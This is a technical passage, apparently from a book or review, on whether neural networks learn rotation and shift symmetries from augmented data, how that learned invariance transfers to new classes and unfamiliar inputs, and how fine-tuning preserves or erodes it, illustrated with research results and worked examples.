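Shen and colleagues used the loss split described earlier to track how much of the loss on held-out data came from equivariance error in three molecular models. EScAIP predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, VoxMol removes noise from three-dimensional grids that show where atoms are, and Proteína turns random noise into protein structures. All three trained on randomly rotated molecules, and in each, equivariance error fell to about 2% or less of the loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps.

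| Model | Share after the early fall | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | 0.1% | rose to 0.3%, then fell to 0.006% by the end |
| VoxMol | about 2%, from 80% at the start | 5–10% at 50,000 steps |
| Proteína | 2% or less | up to 6% after 1 million steps, depending on the noise level |

The later rises in EScAIP and VoxMol occurred because the equivariance error levelled off or fell slowly while the rest of the loss continued to fall, not because the models became less equivariant. The low early figures do not necessarily mean that the equivariance error was small, because the rest of the loss is still large at that stage.

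The equivariance error did rise when Shen and colleagues trained EScAIP on only 500 or 5,000 molecules. The model learned the symmetry just as quickly, but its error on held-out molecules then increased as training continued. They suggest overfitting as the cause. A model can overfit despite random rotations because they only show it the same molecules in new orientations.

Shen and colleagues attribute the fast start to the shape of the loss. After 500 steps, they measured the condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest positive one, for the equivariance part of the loss and for the rest. Gradient descent is slow when this number is high, because a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest. The number for the equivariance part was about 1,000 times lower than for the rest in EScAIP, 100 times lower in Proteína and 10 times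 lower in VoxMol. They measured only a subset of each model's weights, so the results support their explanation but don't prove it.

These results concern rotations of molecules, and other symmetries may be harder to learn. Augmentation is also not the only source of learned invariance, since ordinary photographs already show similar objects in different positions and sizes. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) concluded in *Grounding Inductive Biases in Natural Images* that the training images themselves were the main source of invariance in ImageNet classifiers, and that augmentation only increased it. Convolutional networks and vision transformers were similarly invariant to shifts and changes in scale, despite their different architectures.

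A network cannot learn about a transformation from natural variation if that transformation rarely occurs in the data. Few photographs are upside down, which helps explain why the ordinary networks that Edixhoven and colleagues tested lost so much accuracy on rotated photographs.

### What the weights hold afterwards

Some networks acquire a symmetry when their weights move close to the equivariant subspace. EScAIP is a clear example because rotation does not affect its inner features and only its last layer can break the symmetry. That layer computes the x, y and z components of each force with three separate lists of weights, and the model is equivariant only if the three lists are equal. Shen and colleagues proved that, with the rest of the network fixed, the equivariance error is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the lists and their average. During training, the lists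 became more alike and the error fell.

VoxMol has no such structure, and its inner features did not become equivariant even though its output nearly did. When Shen and colleagues compared the features of a rotated molecule with the rotated features of the original, the median cosine similarity was 0.6, about the same as between different molecules. This test could miss some forms of equivariance, such as the cycling of maps in a G-CNN, but the result rules out the simplest form.

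In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied what a network uses to recognise an image in each orientation. They trained small five-layer networks without convolutions on digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9s because an upside-down 9 looks like a 6. One network had tied weights in its first layer and pooled over the orientations. A second was trained with augmentation alone, and a third with augmentation and a penalty on differences between its raw class scores for different orientations.

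For each image, the researchers made a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the predicted label. They turned the maps back to a common orientation and compared them. A similarity of 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the digit each time.

| Network | Accuracy | Difference in class scores | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
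| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The first two networks were almost equally accurate, but the one with augmentation alone relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned a separate set of features for each orientation, whereas the tied network reuses one set for all of them. In a two-dimensional map of the augmentation-only network's last hidden layer, the four versions of a digit could lie far apart but still within the region for the correct class. Training rewards the correct label, which a network can produce in a different way for each of the four orientations.

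Without weight tying, each set of features depends on the examples that trained it, so the sets may not agree on a new kind of image. Moskalev and colleagues found that the network trained with augmentation alone quickly became less invariant as they blended the digits into pictures of clothing.

The evidence for separate features is indirect. Two saliency maps can differ even if the network uses some of the same hidden units, and distances in a two-dimensional map can be misleading. A network without convolutions also has to learn each feature separately at every position, so it may share less between orientations than a convolutional network would. The VoxMol result suggests that a large convolutional network, too, can produce nearly equivariant output without equivariant inner features.

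The penalty made the saliency maps agree, but it lowered accuracy by more than six points. Moskalev and colleagues found that the penalty made the network less sensitive to all changes in the input, including those that distinguish one digit from another. This lower sensitivity may also explain part of the fall in the score difference, since the measure does not adjust for the overall size of the scores.

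## Whether learned invariance extends to new classes and unfamiliar data

Hospitals use a trained tissue classifier on patches from new scanners, and sometimes on tissue that was not in its training set. If the classifier's symmetry is built in, the symmetry still holds for these unfamiliar images, because the proof for group convolutions only rearranges the terms of a sum and does not depend on pixel values. A G-CNN that meets the conditions on image size therefore gives a patch the same label after a quarter-turn, even if the patch is random noise.

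Augmentation trains a network only on the orbits of the training images. What happens elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. Take a function of two interchangeable sensor readings with one trainable number, c:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Suppose the readings in every training example add up to 1, as in (1, 0), and augmentation adds the swapped copies, such as (0, 1). The last bracket in f is then zero, so f gives 1 in either order for any c. The gradient for c is also zero, so training leaves c at its random starting value. But f gives 3 + 2c on the readings (2, 1) and 3 − 2c on (1, 2). The function is exactly invariant on its training data but may be far from invariant on other inputs.

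An infinite ensemble avoids this problem because c and −c are equally likely starting values, so their effects cancel in the average. A single network has only one value of c, so this cancellation does not occur. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real network departs from invariance on unfamiliar inputs.

### Images unlike the training data

Gruver and colleagues measured the local equivariance error of pretrained classifiers on ImageNet's training and test images, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and on two kinds of medical image, tissue slides and photographs of the retina. The models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger on the medical images. This gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for vision transformers.

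Part of this gap may arise because this measure of error is lower when networks are more confident. They tend to be most confident on their own training images, so the error could rise on medical images even if the underlying scores were no more sensitive to the transformation.

We can also learn little about exact symmetry from the similar gaps. Because of aliasing, neither kind of model in this comparison was guaranteed to be exactly symmetric, even before it was applied to the medical images.

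Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary networks, networks designed for rotation, and untrained networks on rotated digits, using ten of each. Both trained kinds exceeded 98% accuracy on digits. The researchers then measured the invariance of all three kinds on other datasets, ranging from corrupted images to pictures from different domains.

The features of the ordinary networks remained far more invariant than those of the untrained networks, and only slightly less invariant than those of the networks with built-in equivariance. The ordinary networks had therefore learned something about rotation from augmentation that was not specific to digits. In the class probabilities, the networks with built-in equivariance were again more invariant than the ordinary ones. The untrained networks were the most invariant, as they had been on digits, but only because they were insensitive to their input.

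That last result makes it hard to interpret apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images. A digit classifier may give a photograph similar probabilities in every orientation because it has learned rotation invariance, or because nothing in the photograph affects its output much. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance generalises "mildly", and suggest that built-in symmetry may be safer where invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

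The decline was sharper when Moskalev and colleagues blended digits into pictures of clothing. They computed each test image as

blend = (1 − β) × digit + β × clothing,

and raised β from 0 to 1. They tested quarter-turns and, separately, sideways shifts in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other. The invariance error was the divergence between the class probabilities for an image and for its transformed copy. For the networks trained with augmentation alone, this error rose quickly even at small values of β. It stayed low for networks with tied weights, and also for those trained with a penalty on differences between orientations.

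The penalised networks' general insensitivity may explain some of this stability. They kept their accuracy as well as the tied networks did under shifts, but not under quarter-turns.

Built-in symmetry held up better in both studies, but they differ on how much is lost without it. One likely reason is that Moskalev and colleagues used small networks without convolutions, which may share less between orientations than the convolutional networks of Kvinge and colleagues. In addition, the most favourable result of Kvinge and colleagues concerns features, whereas Moskalev and colleagues measured predictions.

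### From large classes to small ones

A network could also learn an invariance for some classes and not others in the same dataset. Suppose a hospital has thousands of patches of a common tumour, mounted at every angle, and five patches of a rare one. Rotation affects both in the same way, so a network that had learned a general rule about rotation would apply it to the rare tumour too.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They built training sets of 7,864 images in which the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. They rotated every image by a random angle in one version, varied the background brightness in another, and varied the stroke thickness in the third. Each image received one fixed transformation, whereas augmentation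 draws a new one each time the image is used. They made 30 training sets for each version, randomly reordering the classes by size each time, to separate the effect of class size from the peculiarities of particular characters.

The networks were less invariant on smaller classes for all three kinds of transformation. Their predicted probabilities changed more when a test image from a smaller class was transformed. If invariance transferred fully, the change would be about the same for large and small classes.

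Small classes contain fewer original character images and fewer examples of the transformation than large ones. Zhou and colleagues separated these two factors by giving every class the same number of original images and adding more transformed versions to the larger classes. The trend persisted, so the variety of transformations within a class seems to matter most.

Showing the network the small classes more often late in training made it more invariant on them but did not remove the trend. Repeating five rotated characters adds no new angles. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the transformations, without giving it class labels, and used it to augment the small classes. This worked for backgrounds and strokes. They did not try it for rotation because they knew of no network of that type that had learned to rotate images. For rotation, an engineer can write the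 augmentation by hand.

### Letters confined to part of the canvas

Biscione and Bowers produced a more extreme failure by restricting where each class appeared. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on handwritten letters 50 pixels wide, placed on a black canvas 224 pixels wide. In one experiment they divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each. Although training covered the whole canvas, the network recognised each letter only in the area where that letter had appeared.

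A second set of experiments treated the upper-right quarter of the canvas differently from the rest:

| Letters in the upper right | Letters elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Partial recognition in the upper right |
| T to Z only | A to S only | A to S not recognised in the upper right |
| All | 1, 10, 20 or 25 of the 26 | The remaining letters never recognised elsewhere |

The last row shows that even when 25 letters appeared all over the canvas, the network did not recognise the 26th outside the one quarter where it had appeared.

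This is not quite a pure test of transfer, because position carried information about the class. If Z appears only in the upper right, a letter anywhere else is not a Z, and a network can use that fact to lower its training loss. The network could have identified each letter by shape alone, but nothing in the data discouraged it from using position too. In the experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the transformations were equally common in every class, which avoids this problem, and transfer was still poor.

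### Why more variety in one class can hurt another

*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* addresses the question with a theory of neural kernels. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) belongs to a line of work that studies very wide networks by treating them as kernel predictors. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel predictor computes a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples,

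f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where training chooses the weights αᵢ to fit the labels. In the simplest version of the theory, the network's architecture fixes the kernel, and training cannot change it.

A small calculation with two characters, A and B, each in four orientations, shows what can go wrong. A has the label −1 and B has the label +1, and the sign of f decides the class. Suppose an image has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to the other character in the same orientation, 0.1 to the same character in another orientation, and 0 to everything else.

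If the training set contains only an upright A and an upright B, the weights that fit the labels are −2 and 2. An upside-down B is similar only to the upright B, so its score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the predictor correctly labels it B.

Now add the other three orientations of A to the training set. The weight of the upright B becomes 1.86 and each turned A has a weight of −0.69. The upside-down B also resembles the upside-down A, so its score is

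0.1 × 1.86 − 0.5 × 0.69 = −0.16,

and the predictor labels it A. Showing A in every orientation has made the predictor worse at recognising a turned B, because the turned B looks more like a turned A than like an upright B.

If the similarity between two orientations of a character were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the score would be 0.12 and the label would be correct. Whether the model recognises B in new orientations therefore depends on how similar the architecture makes an image to its own rotated copies, compared with images of other classes in the same orientation. With built-in invariance, a rotated B has exactly the same similarity to every training image as an upright B, so it gets the same score.

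The letter experiments follow this pattern. Letters were partly recognisable in the upper-right quarter when it had been empty in training, but not when other letters had filled it. Unlike a fixed kernel, real networks change their features during training, so they could in principle learn a general rule that this calculation excludes.

### When invariance did reach new objects

Biscione and Bowers also found that networks can learn translation invariance that extends to unfamiliar data. They trained four convolutional networks on ten-class datasets with objects placed anywhere on the canvas. The datasets included digits, Japanese characters, clothing and three-dimensional objects. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the invariance of each network's features on the datasets it had not been trained on. Their invariance metric, on which 1 is perfect, averaged 0.83 (± 0.1). For untrained networks,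 it was almost always below 0.2.

A network trained on shifted digits therefore represented a shoe in much the same way wherever the shoe appeared. This is good evidence that networks don't always learn invariance one class at a time.

The two sets of results are consistent if invariance depends mainly on whether position helped the network tell classes apart during training. In the successful case, position never helped because every class appeared everywhere, so the network could discard it. In the letter experiments, position was a reliable clue for at least some classes. The network had never trained on new classes, such as the shoe, so it had not associated them with any position.

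Learned invariance may transfer less well for some symmetries than for shifts. To become invariant to shifts, a convolutional network mainly has to learn to discard position, but for rotation it would also have to learn rotated copies of its filters. The metric also measures features rather than labels, so a classifier attached to those features could still be sensitive to the remaining differences. Even so, anyone relying on augmentation should apply it to every class, with the same range of transformations, including the classes that seem to need it least.

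### Orientations missing from the training data

Another kind of unfamiliar input is a familiar object in an orientation that training never included. Wang tested such inputs on networks that predict how objects will move, using a simulated robot pushing a block across a table in some experiments and three-dimensional point clouds in others. Training covered only some orientations, such as turns between 0° and 90° about one axis. Wang then rotated the test examples into the remaining orientations and divided the largest error there by the error in the familiar range.

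For an equivariant network, this ratio has to be 1. If the network predicts p for an input whose correct answer is y, then it predicts gp for the rotated input, whose correct answer is gy. Rotation does not change lengths, so

‖gp − gy‖ = ‖g(p − y)‖ = ‖p − y‖.

The error is the same in both orientations for any weights, including random ones, so Wang treats the measured ratio of 1.00 as a check that the code is correct, not as a discovery.

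The unconstrained networks could have behaved differently. Trained on the same examples without augmentation, they had a median ratio of 12.7 for the block and 17.2 for rotations of the point clouds, over five training runs each. Wang found a similar contrast in recordings of a real robot arm that pointed downwards most of the time. When Wang rotated those recordings in all directions, an unconstrained network's average error was 11.4 times its error on the originals, while the equivariant network's ratio was still 1.000.

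Augmentation removed most of the difference when it covered the whole group, leaving ratios of 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three. On the same test, unconstrained networks without augmentation had ratios of 67 and 951. This test was harsher than the one that produced the figures of 12.7 and 17.2, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

The unconstrained networks needed examples of the orientations missing from their training data, and more examples of the other orientations did not replace them. In two dimensions, Wang augmented the training data with rotations from 0° to 180° and tested on the other half of the circle. The smallest network with the least data had 29.8 times as much error on the uncovered orientations as on the covered ones. For a much wider network with 16 times as many examples, the ratio was 48.9. More data reduced the error in both halves, but the ratio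 rose because the error fell faster in the covered half. In three dimensions, with rotations of up to 90° covered, the ratio stayed between 41 and 106 at every size tested.

### A constant error need not be a low one

The ratio conceals how well a network performs. An untrained equivariant network has a perfect ratio of 1 and useless predictions. Wang therefore also reports the errors themselves, scaled so that 1 is the error of predicting that nothing moves. These are the results for the point clouds, averaged over three runs:

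| Training examples | Equivariant network, all orientations | Unconstrained network, familiar orientations | Unconstrained network, random orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 2.03 |
| 64 | 0.677 | 0.565 | 2.07 |
| 128 | 0.647 | 0.327 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the unconstrained network had half the error of the equivariant network in the training orientations. In random orientations, it had seven times the equivariant network's error and three times the error of predicting no movement. The equivariant network's error was 0.433 in all orientations, which is only moderately good. The unconstrained network is the better choice here if the objects are known to always stay within the training orientations.

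These runs all used the same number of training steps. When Wang trained the unconstrained network for longer on larger datasets from the familiar range, its error in unfamiliar orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192 as the network fitted the familiar range more closely.

The guarantee also depends on the world having the symmetry. Wang broke the symmetry by adding a squeeze along one fixed direction, which no rotation-equivariant network can represent. At the strongest setting, with 512 examples, the equivariant network's error across all orientations rose from 0.438 to 0.836. The unconstrained network's error fell from 2.252 to 0.943, because it could learn the squeeze without seeing new orientations. The equivariant network still had slightly lower error, but with five runs per setting, no individual comparison was statistically significant. Most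 of these experiments also used artificial worlds that Wang built from the same kinds of operation as the equivariant network, which probably lowered its errors.

Built-in symmetry therefore protects a tissue classifier against changes in orientation, but not necessarily against other changes in the data. If the training slides were all upright and the new ones are not, a G-CNN will be as accurate on the turned slides as on the same slides upright. If the new slides come from a scanner with different colours, the G-CNN will still give each patch the same label in all four orientations, but the colours may make that label wrong. It could be exactly invariant and only 60% accurate on the new scanner. An augmented network that handles the colours better could be 80% accurate, even if some of its labels change when the slide turns, and would usually be more useful to a pathologist.

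## What fine-tuning does to learned invariance

An unconstrained network's symmetry depends on its weights, which fine-tuning changes. If a hospital fine-tunes a rotation-invariant tissue classifier on slides that are all upright, without random rotations, the classifier may stay invariant, but nothing in the training maintains that invariance.

### How one-sided data move the weights

The layer for two interchangeable sensors makes the drift easy to calculate. Suppose pretraining has left its free matrix at the identity, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which is exactly equivariant. Fine-tuning then uses only the input (1, 0), with target (0, 0) and step size 0.1. Each step multiplies the top-left entry by 0.9 and leaves the other entries alone, so after ten steps the matrix is

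[[0.349, 0], [0, 1]].

Training has shrunk the output for (1, 0) to (0.349, 0), as intended. The output for the swapped input (0, 1) is still (0, 1), whereas an equivariant layer would give (0, 0.349).

In the nearest equivariant matrix, both of these corners equal 0.674, the average of their original values. Each original value differs from that average by 0.3257, so the squared distance from the equivariant subspace is 2 × 0.3257² = 0.212.

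The equivariance error is the variance of the predictions for an input and its swapped copy, divided by the number of outputs. The layer gives (0.349, 0) for the original input. Swapping the input, running the layer and swapping the output back gives (1, 0). Each prediction differs from the average by 0.3257, so the variance is 0.106, and dividing by two outputs gives 0.053.

In this example, the error is always a quarter of the squared distance. After the first step, the squared distance was only 0.005 and the error 0.00125. By the tenth step, the distance had grown by a factor of 6.5 and the error by a factor of 42.

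Shen and colleagues prove a similar relationship for a broad class of networks. Write θ⊥ for the part of the weights that lies outside the equivariant subspace. Near the subspace,

λ₁‖θ⊥‖² ≤ equivariance error ≤ λ₂‖θ⊥‖²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants, and the theorem allows corrections of the order of ‖θ⊥‖³. The non-linear functions must be equivariant, the loss must not change when the prediction and the answer transform together, and the data must not be degenerate. The group must also be compact, which includes rotations but not unlimited shifts. The theorem concerns the weights themselves, so it doesn't matter whether pretraining or fine-tuning produced them.

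The upper bound is the useful one for fine-tuning because it means a small drift does very little harm. Halving the drift cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter.

The lower bound assumes that leaving the subspace immediately breaks the output's invariance. This assumption fails for the earlier two-weight network, (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². Moving its weights from (0, 0) to (d, −d) takes them out of the chosen subspace, but the output stays exactly invariant.

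Shen and colleagues also show that the gradient of the equivariance error is at most proportional to the distance from the subspace. The pull back towards the subspace is therefore weak while the drift is small, even if the new data include every orientation.

In the sensor example, the loss approaches zero as the top-left entry does, and the matrix converges to [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which has an equivariance error of 0.125. If the target had been (1, 0), which the pretrained layer already produces, the weights would not have changed. One-sided data do nothing to preserve the symmetry, but how much of it is lost depends on how much the network has to change to fit the new task.

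Training can also produce the same final matrix because the new data contradict the symmetry. Suppose the data also contain the input (0, 1), with target (0, 1). The two inputs now require different treatment, and training again leads to [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. Adding swapped copies would have protected the symmetry in the original example without reducing accuracy, but here it would give the network two conflicting targets for each input.

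### Fine-tuning on objects in one place

Biscione and Bowers ran a similar experiment on whole networks, with shifts instead of swaps. They used five datasets of ten classes each. The easiest had one picture of an object per class, and the hardest had computer-rendered three-dimensional objects from a collection called ShapeNet, seen from many angles. The other three had handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing. The items and the black canvas were the same size as in the letter experiments. Each dataset had two versions, one with every item at the middle of the left edge and one where items could be anywhere on the canvas.

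Their first experiment compared networks that started from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet. It covered seven convolutional networks:

- ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and AlexNet
- VGG16, with and without batch normalisation (a step that rescales features during training)
- two modified versions of the batch-normalised VGG16, one with Zhang's blurred pooling and one with the wider padding of Kayhan and van Gemert

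The researchers trained all the weights on items at the left edge of the canvas until accuracy there reached at least 95%. They then tested the networks on the same items across the whole canvas, so a fall in accuracy could only come from the change of position.

The pretrained networks were more accurate at the new positions in every case. Without pretraining, AlexNet and the plain VGG16 did no better than chance, and most networks lost accuracy after a short displacement. Blurred pooling and wider padding helped slightly, but pretraining helped both modified networks much more.

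VGG16 gave a particularly clear result on the 26 handwritten letters. After training on letters in one position, the network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 84% of letters across the canvas, while the one that started from random weights recognised 5%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. Much of the invariance therefore survived fine-tuning on data with no variation in position.

The pretrained networks recognised fewer shifted items after fine-tuning on the ShapeNet objects than after fine-tuning on digits or on the ten single pictures. This suggests that fine-tuning on harder tasks does more damage to learned invariance.

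Biscione and Bowers suspected that the invariance came from random crops during ImageNet pretraining, which put the same object in different parts of the image. In their second experiment, they replaced ImageNet with their own shifted datasets. They pretrained ResNet-50, AlexNet and both standard versions of VGG16 on one dataset with items all over the canvas, fine-tuned them on each dataset with items at the left edge, and tested them on the shifted version of the fine-tuning dataset. They repeated every combination three times.

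Most combinations gave results far above chance, but the order of the datasets mattered. Networks usually kept their invariance when fine-tuned on an easier dataset than the one used for pretraining, but often failed when the new dataset was harder. For example, pretraining on shifted digits helped with the ten single pictures and, less so, with Japanese characters, but not with clothing or ShapeNet objects. Pretraining on the ten single pictures gave poor results on every other dataset.

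The most telling experiment used the same objects in both stages of training. Networks first learned to recognise ShapeNet objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, then trained further on those objects at the left edge only. Their accuracy on shifted objects dropped to 79.56%. The networks had no new classes to learn, so the restricted positions alone were enough to damage their existing ability. A similar loss occurred with clothing.

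By contrast, a VGG16 pretrained on shifted letters and fine-tuned on digits at a single position recognised 96.8% of shifted digits. Letters and digits are both made of simple pen strokes, so the network probably needed to change little to learn the digits.

### Was the invariance ever there?

A fine-tuned network may fail on shifted objects because pretraining never gave it an invariance that covers those objects. To test this, Biscione and Bowers used their invariance metric to compare features in the layer just before the output when each object was at the left edge and when it was up to 170 pixels to the right.

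Before fine-tuning, the metric averaged 0.83 on datasets the networks had not trained on. After fine-tuning on items in one place, it was lower on average. As with accuracy, networks pretrained on hard datasets mostly kept a high score. Networks pretrained on the ten single pictures had learned shift invariance that extended to other objects, but they lost much of it during fine-tuning.

They attribute the loss to catastrophic interference, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier ability depends on. A network pretrained on simple pictures lacks the features needed to tell three-dimensional objects apart, so fine-tuning has to change many of its weights. A network pretrained on complex objects already has features that are good enough for digits, so more of the weights responsible for invariance can stay unchanged.

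This explanation fits the results and the sensor example, but the experiments did not measure how far the weights moved. Biscione and Bowers also suggest a more specific explanation for the ShapeNet result, which is that the networks learned to ignore the parts of the canvas that were empty during fine-tuning. Both explanations could be true. Measuring the weights or comparing several step sizes would help show how much of the damage depends on how far the weights moved.

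The training settings probably made the damage worse. In the first experiment, the pretrained networks were fine-tuned until they converged, with no layers frozen and at the same fixed step size as the networks that started from random weights. A smaller step size for the backbone, like the one Chen and colleagues used, should limit the drift.

A fine-tuned network can also inherit gaps in its pretraining. Biscione and Bowers pretrained VGG16 on letters everywhere except in the upper-right quarter of the canvas, then fine-tuned it on digits in one place. The network recognised digits throughout the area where letters had appeared, but only some of those in the upper-right quarter. When that quarter had contained only the letters T to Z during pretraining, the network tended to misclassify digits there, though the boundary was less sharp than for letters. Testing a model only in the positions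 or orientations found in the fine-tuning data would miss such a gap.

These networks were standard image classifiers in 2021. The results show that fine-tuning can remove a learned invariance, but they are a poor guide to how much a large 2026 pathology model would lose. Its pretraining is much more varied, so it may need to change less for a new task.

### When fine-tuning adds invariance

Fine-tuning can also make a network more invariant to transformations if the new data contain them and the labels don't depend on them. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, built a dataset that let them control the transformations. They pasted photographs of 61 objects onto natural backgrounds and applied 18 kinds of transformation to the objects, including rotation, blur and changes of colour. Each object was one class.

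In each pair of networks, one was pretrained with the three kinds of transformation used in the later task, and the other with three different kinds. For example, if the later task used rotation, blur and reduced colour depth, the second network might have been pretrained with shifts, changes of size and inverted colours. Both networks then had to recognise objects in the later task.

The matched networks were clearly more accurate when their backbones were frozen and they were given new output layers. On this artificial dataset, the choice of transformations generally mattered more than the network's architecture or the amount of pretraining data. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, a network with the wrong invariances needed roughly 20 times as many training examples to make up the difference.

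Speicher and colleagues then trained all the weights on the later task for another 50 passes through the data. With only 200 examples, the matched networks still did clearly better than the mismatched ones. The difference shrank with 2,000 examples, because the mismatched networks had enough data to adapt. The matched networks did at least as well in every comparison.

The simplest explanation is that full fine-tuning gave the mismatched networks the invariances they lacked. This conclusion rests on accuracy, because the researchers did not measure invariance again after full fine-tuning, and some of the improvement may have come from learning the new objects better. They also did not check whether the networks lost their old invariances, which would matter to a hospital if its next batch of slides might resemble the original training data.

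Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs, using 100 passes over handwritten digits rotated by any angle. It then misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, while the original G-CNN of Cohen and Welling had misclassified 2.28%. Of six networks designed for rotation, four had higher error rates than the transformer, and the best misclassified 0.68%.

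The transformer's layers don't guarantee rotation invariance, so it must have learned to handle rotated digits from data. Gruver and colleagues treat its low error as a strong proxy for invariance, which is reasonable when the test digits appear in every orientation. But accuracy alone can't prove that the model gives a digit the same label when it is rotated.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of built-in symmetry. The transformer benefited from large-scale pretraining, and the G-CNN was exactly equivariant only to quarter-turns, while the digits were at arbitrary angles. The result does show that a flexible pretrained model can compete with specialised networks if its fine-tuning data cover the symmetry. It provides little evidence about fine-tuning on upright digits alone.

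Kvinge and colleagues tracked invariance during training. They used overhead photographs of ships, which have no natural upright orientation, and four architectures: ResNet-50, AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and LeViT-192, a vision transformer. For each architecture, they trained five networks from random weights and five from ImageNet weights. Every 200 training steps, up to step 10,000, they measured how much the features changed when the images were rotated by multiples of 45°.

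The features of the pretrained networks became slightly more invariant during training, while those of the networks trained from scratch became slightly less so. Overall, though, the networks trained from scratch had more invariant features. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet contains few upside-down objects, so weights pretrained on it start without full rotation invariance and have to gain more from the ships.

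The pretrained networks had less invariant features but were slightly more accurate. When the researchers measured the invariance of the class probabilities instead of the features, it was unclear which group was more invariant.

### Tasks that reward or punish an invariance

Not every invariance in a pretrained model may suit the task it is used for. A tissue classifier should ignore a slide's orientation, but a model that controls how a microscope turns the slide needs to detect that orientation. Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, tested how much this matters by pretraining three copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels.

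The "spatial" network learned to produce similar features for different crops and mirror images of a photograph. The "appearance" network did the same for changes of colour, conversion to grey and blur. The "default" network trained with all of these. The researchers then froze the networks and fitted a simple linear predictor to their features for each of several tasks:

| Task | Measure | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
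|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of photograph (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| Object categories (Caltech101) | Accuracy | 87% | 65% | 57% |
| Flower species | Accuracy | 83% | 74% | 20% |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | R² | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | R² | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Body pose | R² | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictor explains, so higher is better. Each invariance helped with some tasks and hurt others. The spatial network was far better than the appearance network at recognising flowers, probably because colour helps distinguish species. The appearance network was far better at locating facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, because it had kept more information about position. The results for pose were less clear, since the default network did best and the other two were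 almost level.

Ericsson and colleagues also found that joining the features of all three networks into one list gave the best average score, 0.71 compared with 0.67 for the default network. An engineer who doesn't know which invariances a later task will need could keep several sets of features this way, but would have to run more than one network.

None of these networks could change its features for the new task. Full fine-tuning on a landmark task would push the spatial network back toward greater sensitivity to position. The engineer would consider this loss of invariance a success.

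Speicher and colleagues show that pretraining can discard information a later task needs by teaching a network to ignore it. They pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs, so the objects were irrelevant. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer to identify the pasted objects. With ten possible objects, it was right 15% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A network pretrained without pasted objects reached 56% on the same task.

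The researchers varied how closely the pasted object correlated with the photograph's class during pretraining. The stronger the correlation, the more information about the object the features retained. Even an imperfect correlation between orientation and diagnosis in a hospital's slides could likewise make fine-tuned features sensitive to orientation.

Unneeded invariances are fairly harmless unless they remove information the later task depends on. When Speicher and colleagues pretrained networks with more kinds of transformation than the later task contained, accuracy stayed close to 100%. The more of the task's transformations pretraining omitted, the further accuracy fell. Pretraining with a broad set of augmentations is therefore a sensible default, provided that they all preserve the information the task needs.

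### Changed features or a biased output layer

A fine-tuned classifier can become sensitive to orientation even if its features are exactly as invariant as before. In that case, the new output layer causes the sensitivity, which can be large.

Suppose the backbone gives each patch two features. The first is 1 for a tumour and −1 for healthy tissue. The second is a trace of orientation, equal to r for an upright patch and −r for an upside-down one. By accident, every tumour in the new training set is upright and every healthy patch is upside down. The engineers freeze the backbone and train a linear output layer, starting from zero weights, to give 1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue. With squared error, gradient descent leads to the weights

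(1, r) / (1 + r²).

An upside-down tumour has features (1, −r), so its score is

(1 − r²) / (1 + r²).

If r = 0.2, the score is 0.92 and the label is still correct. If r = 2, the score is −0.6 and the classifier labels the tumour healthy. The backbone is unchanged in both cases, but the new output layer has learned to use a difference between orientations that was already in the backbone's output.

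If the features were exactly invariant, r would be zero and the accident in the data would do no harm. If they are only approximately invariant, it can still do harm, but the smaller the remaining differences are, the less a new output layer can use them.

It is also better to measure the features' invariance on the new images both before and after fine-tuning. In tests by Speicher and colleagues, networks were less invariant on real photographs than on the artificial images they had trained on, even before fine-tuning. Their sensitivity score divides the distance between two transformed versions of an image by the average distance between images, so a lower score means more invariance. For the transformation a network had trained on, the score averaged 0.14 on the original kind of data, 0.15 with new objects and 0.37 on CIFAR-10. An engineer who measured invariance on the old data before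 fine-tuning and on the new data afterwards might blame fine-tuning for a difference that was there from the start.

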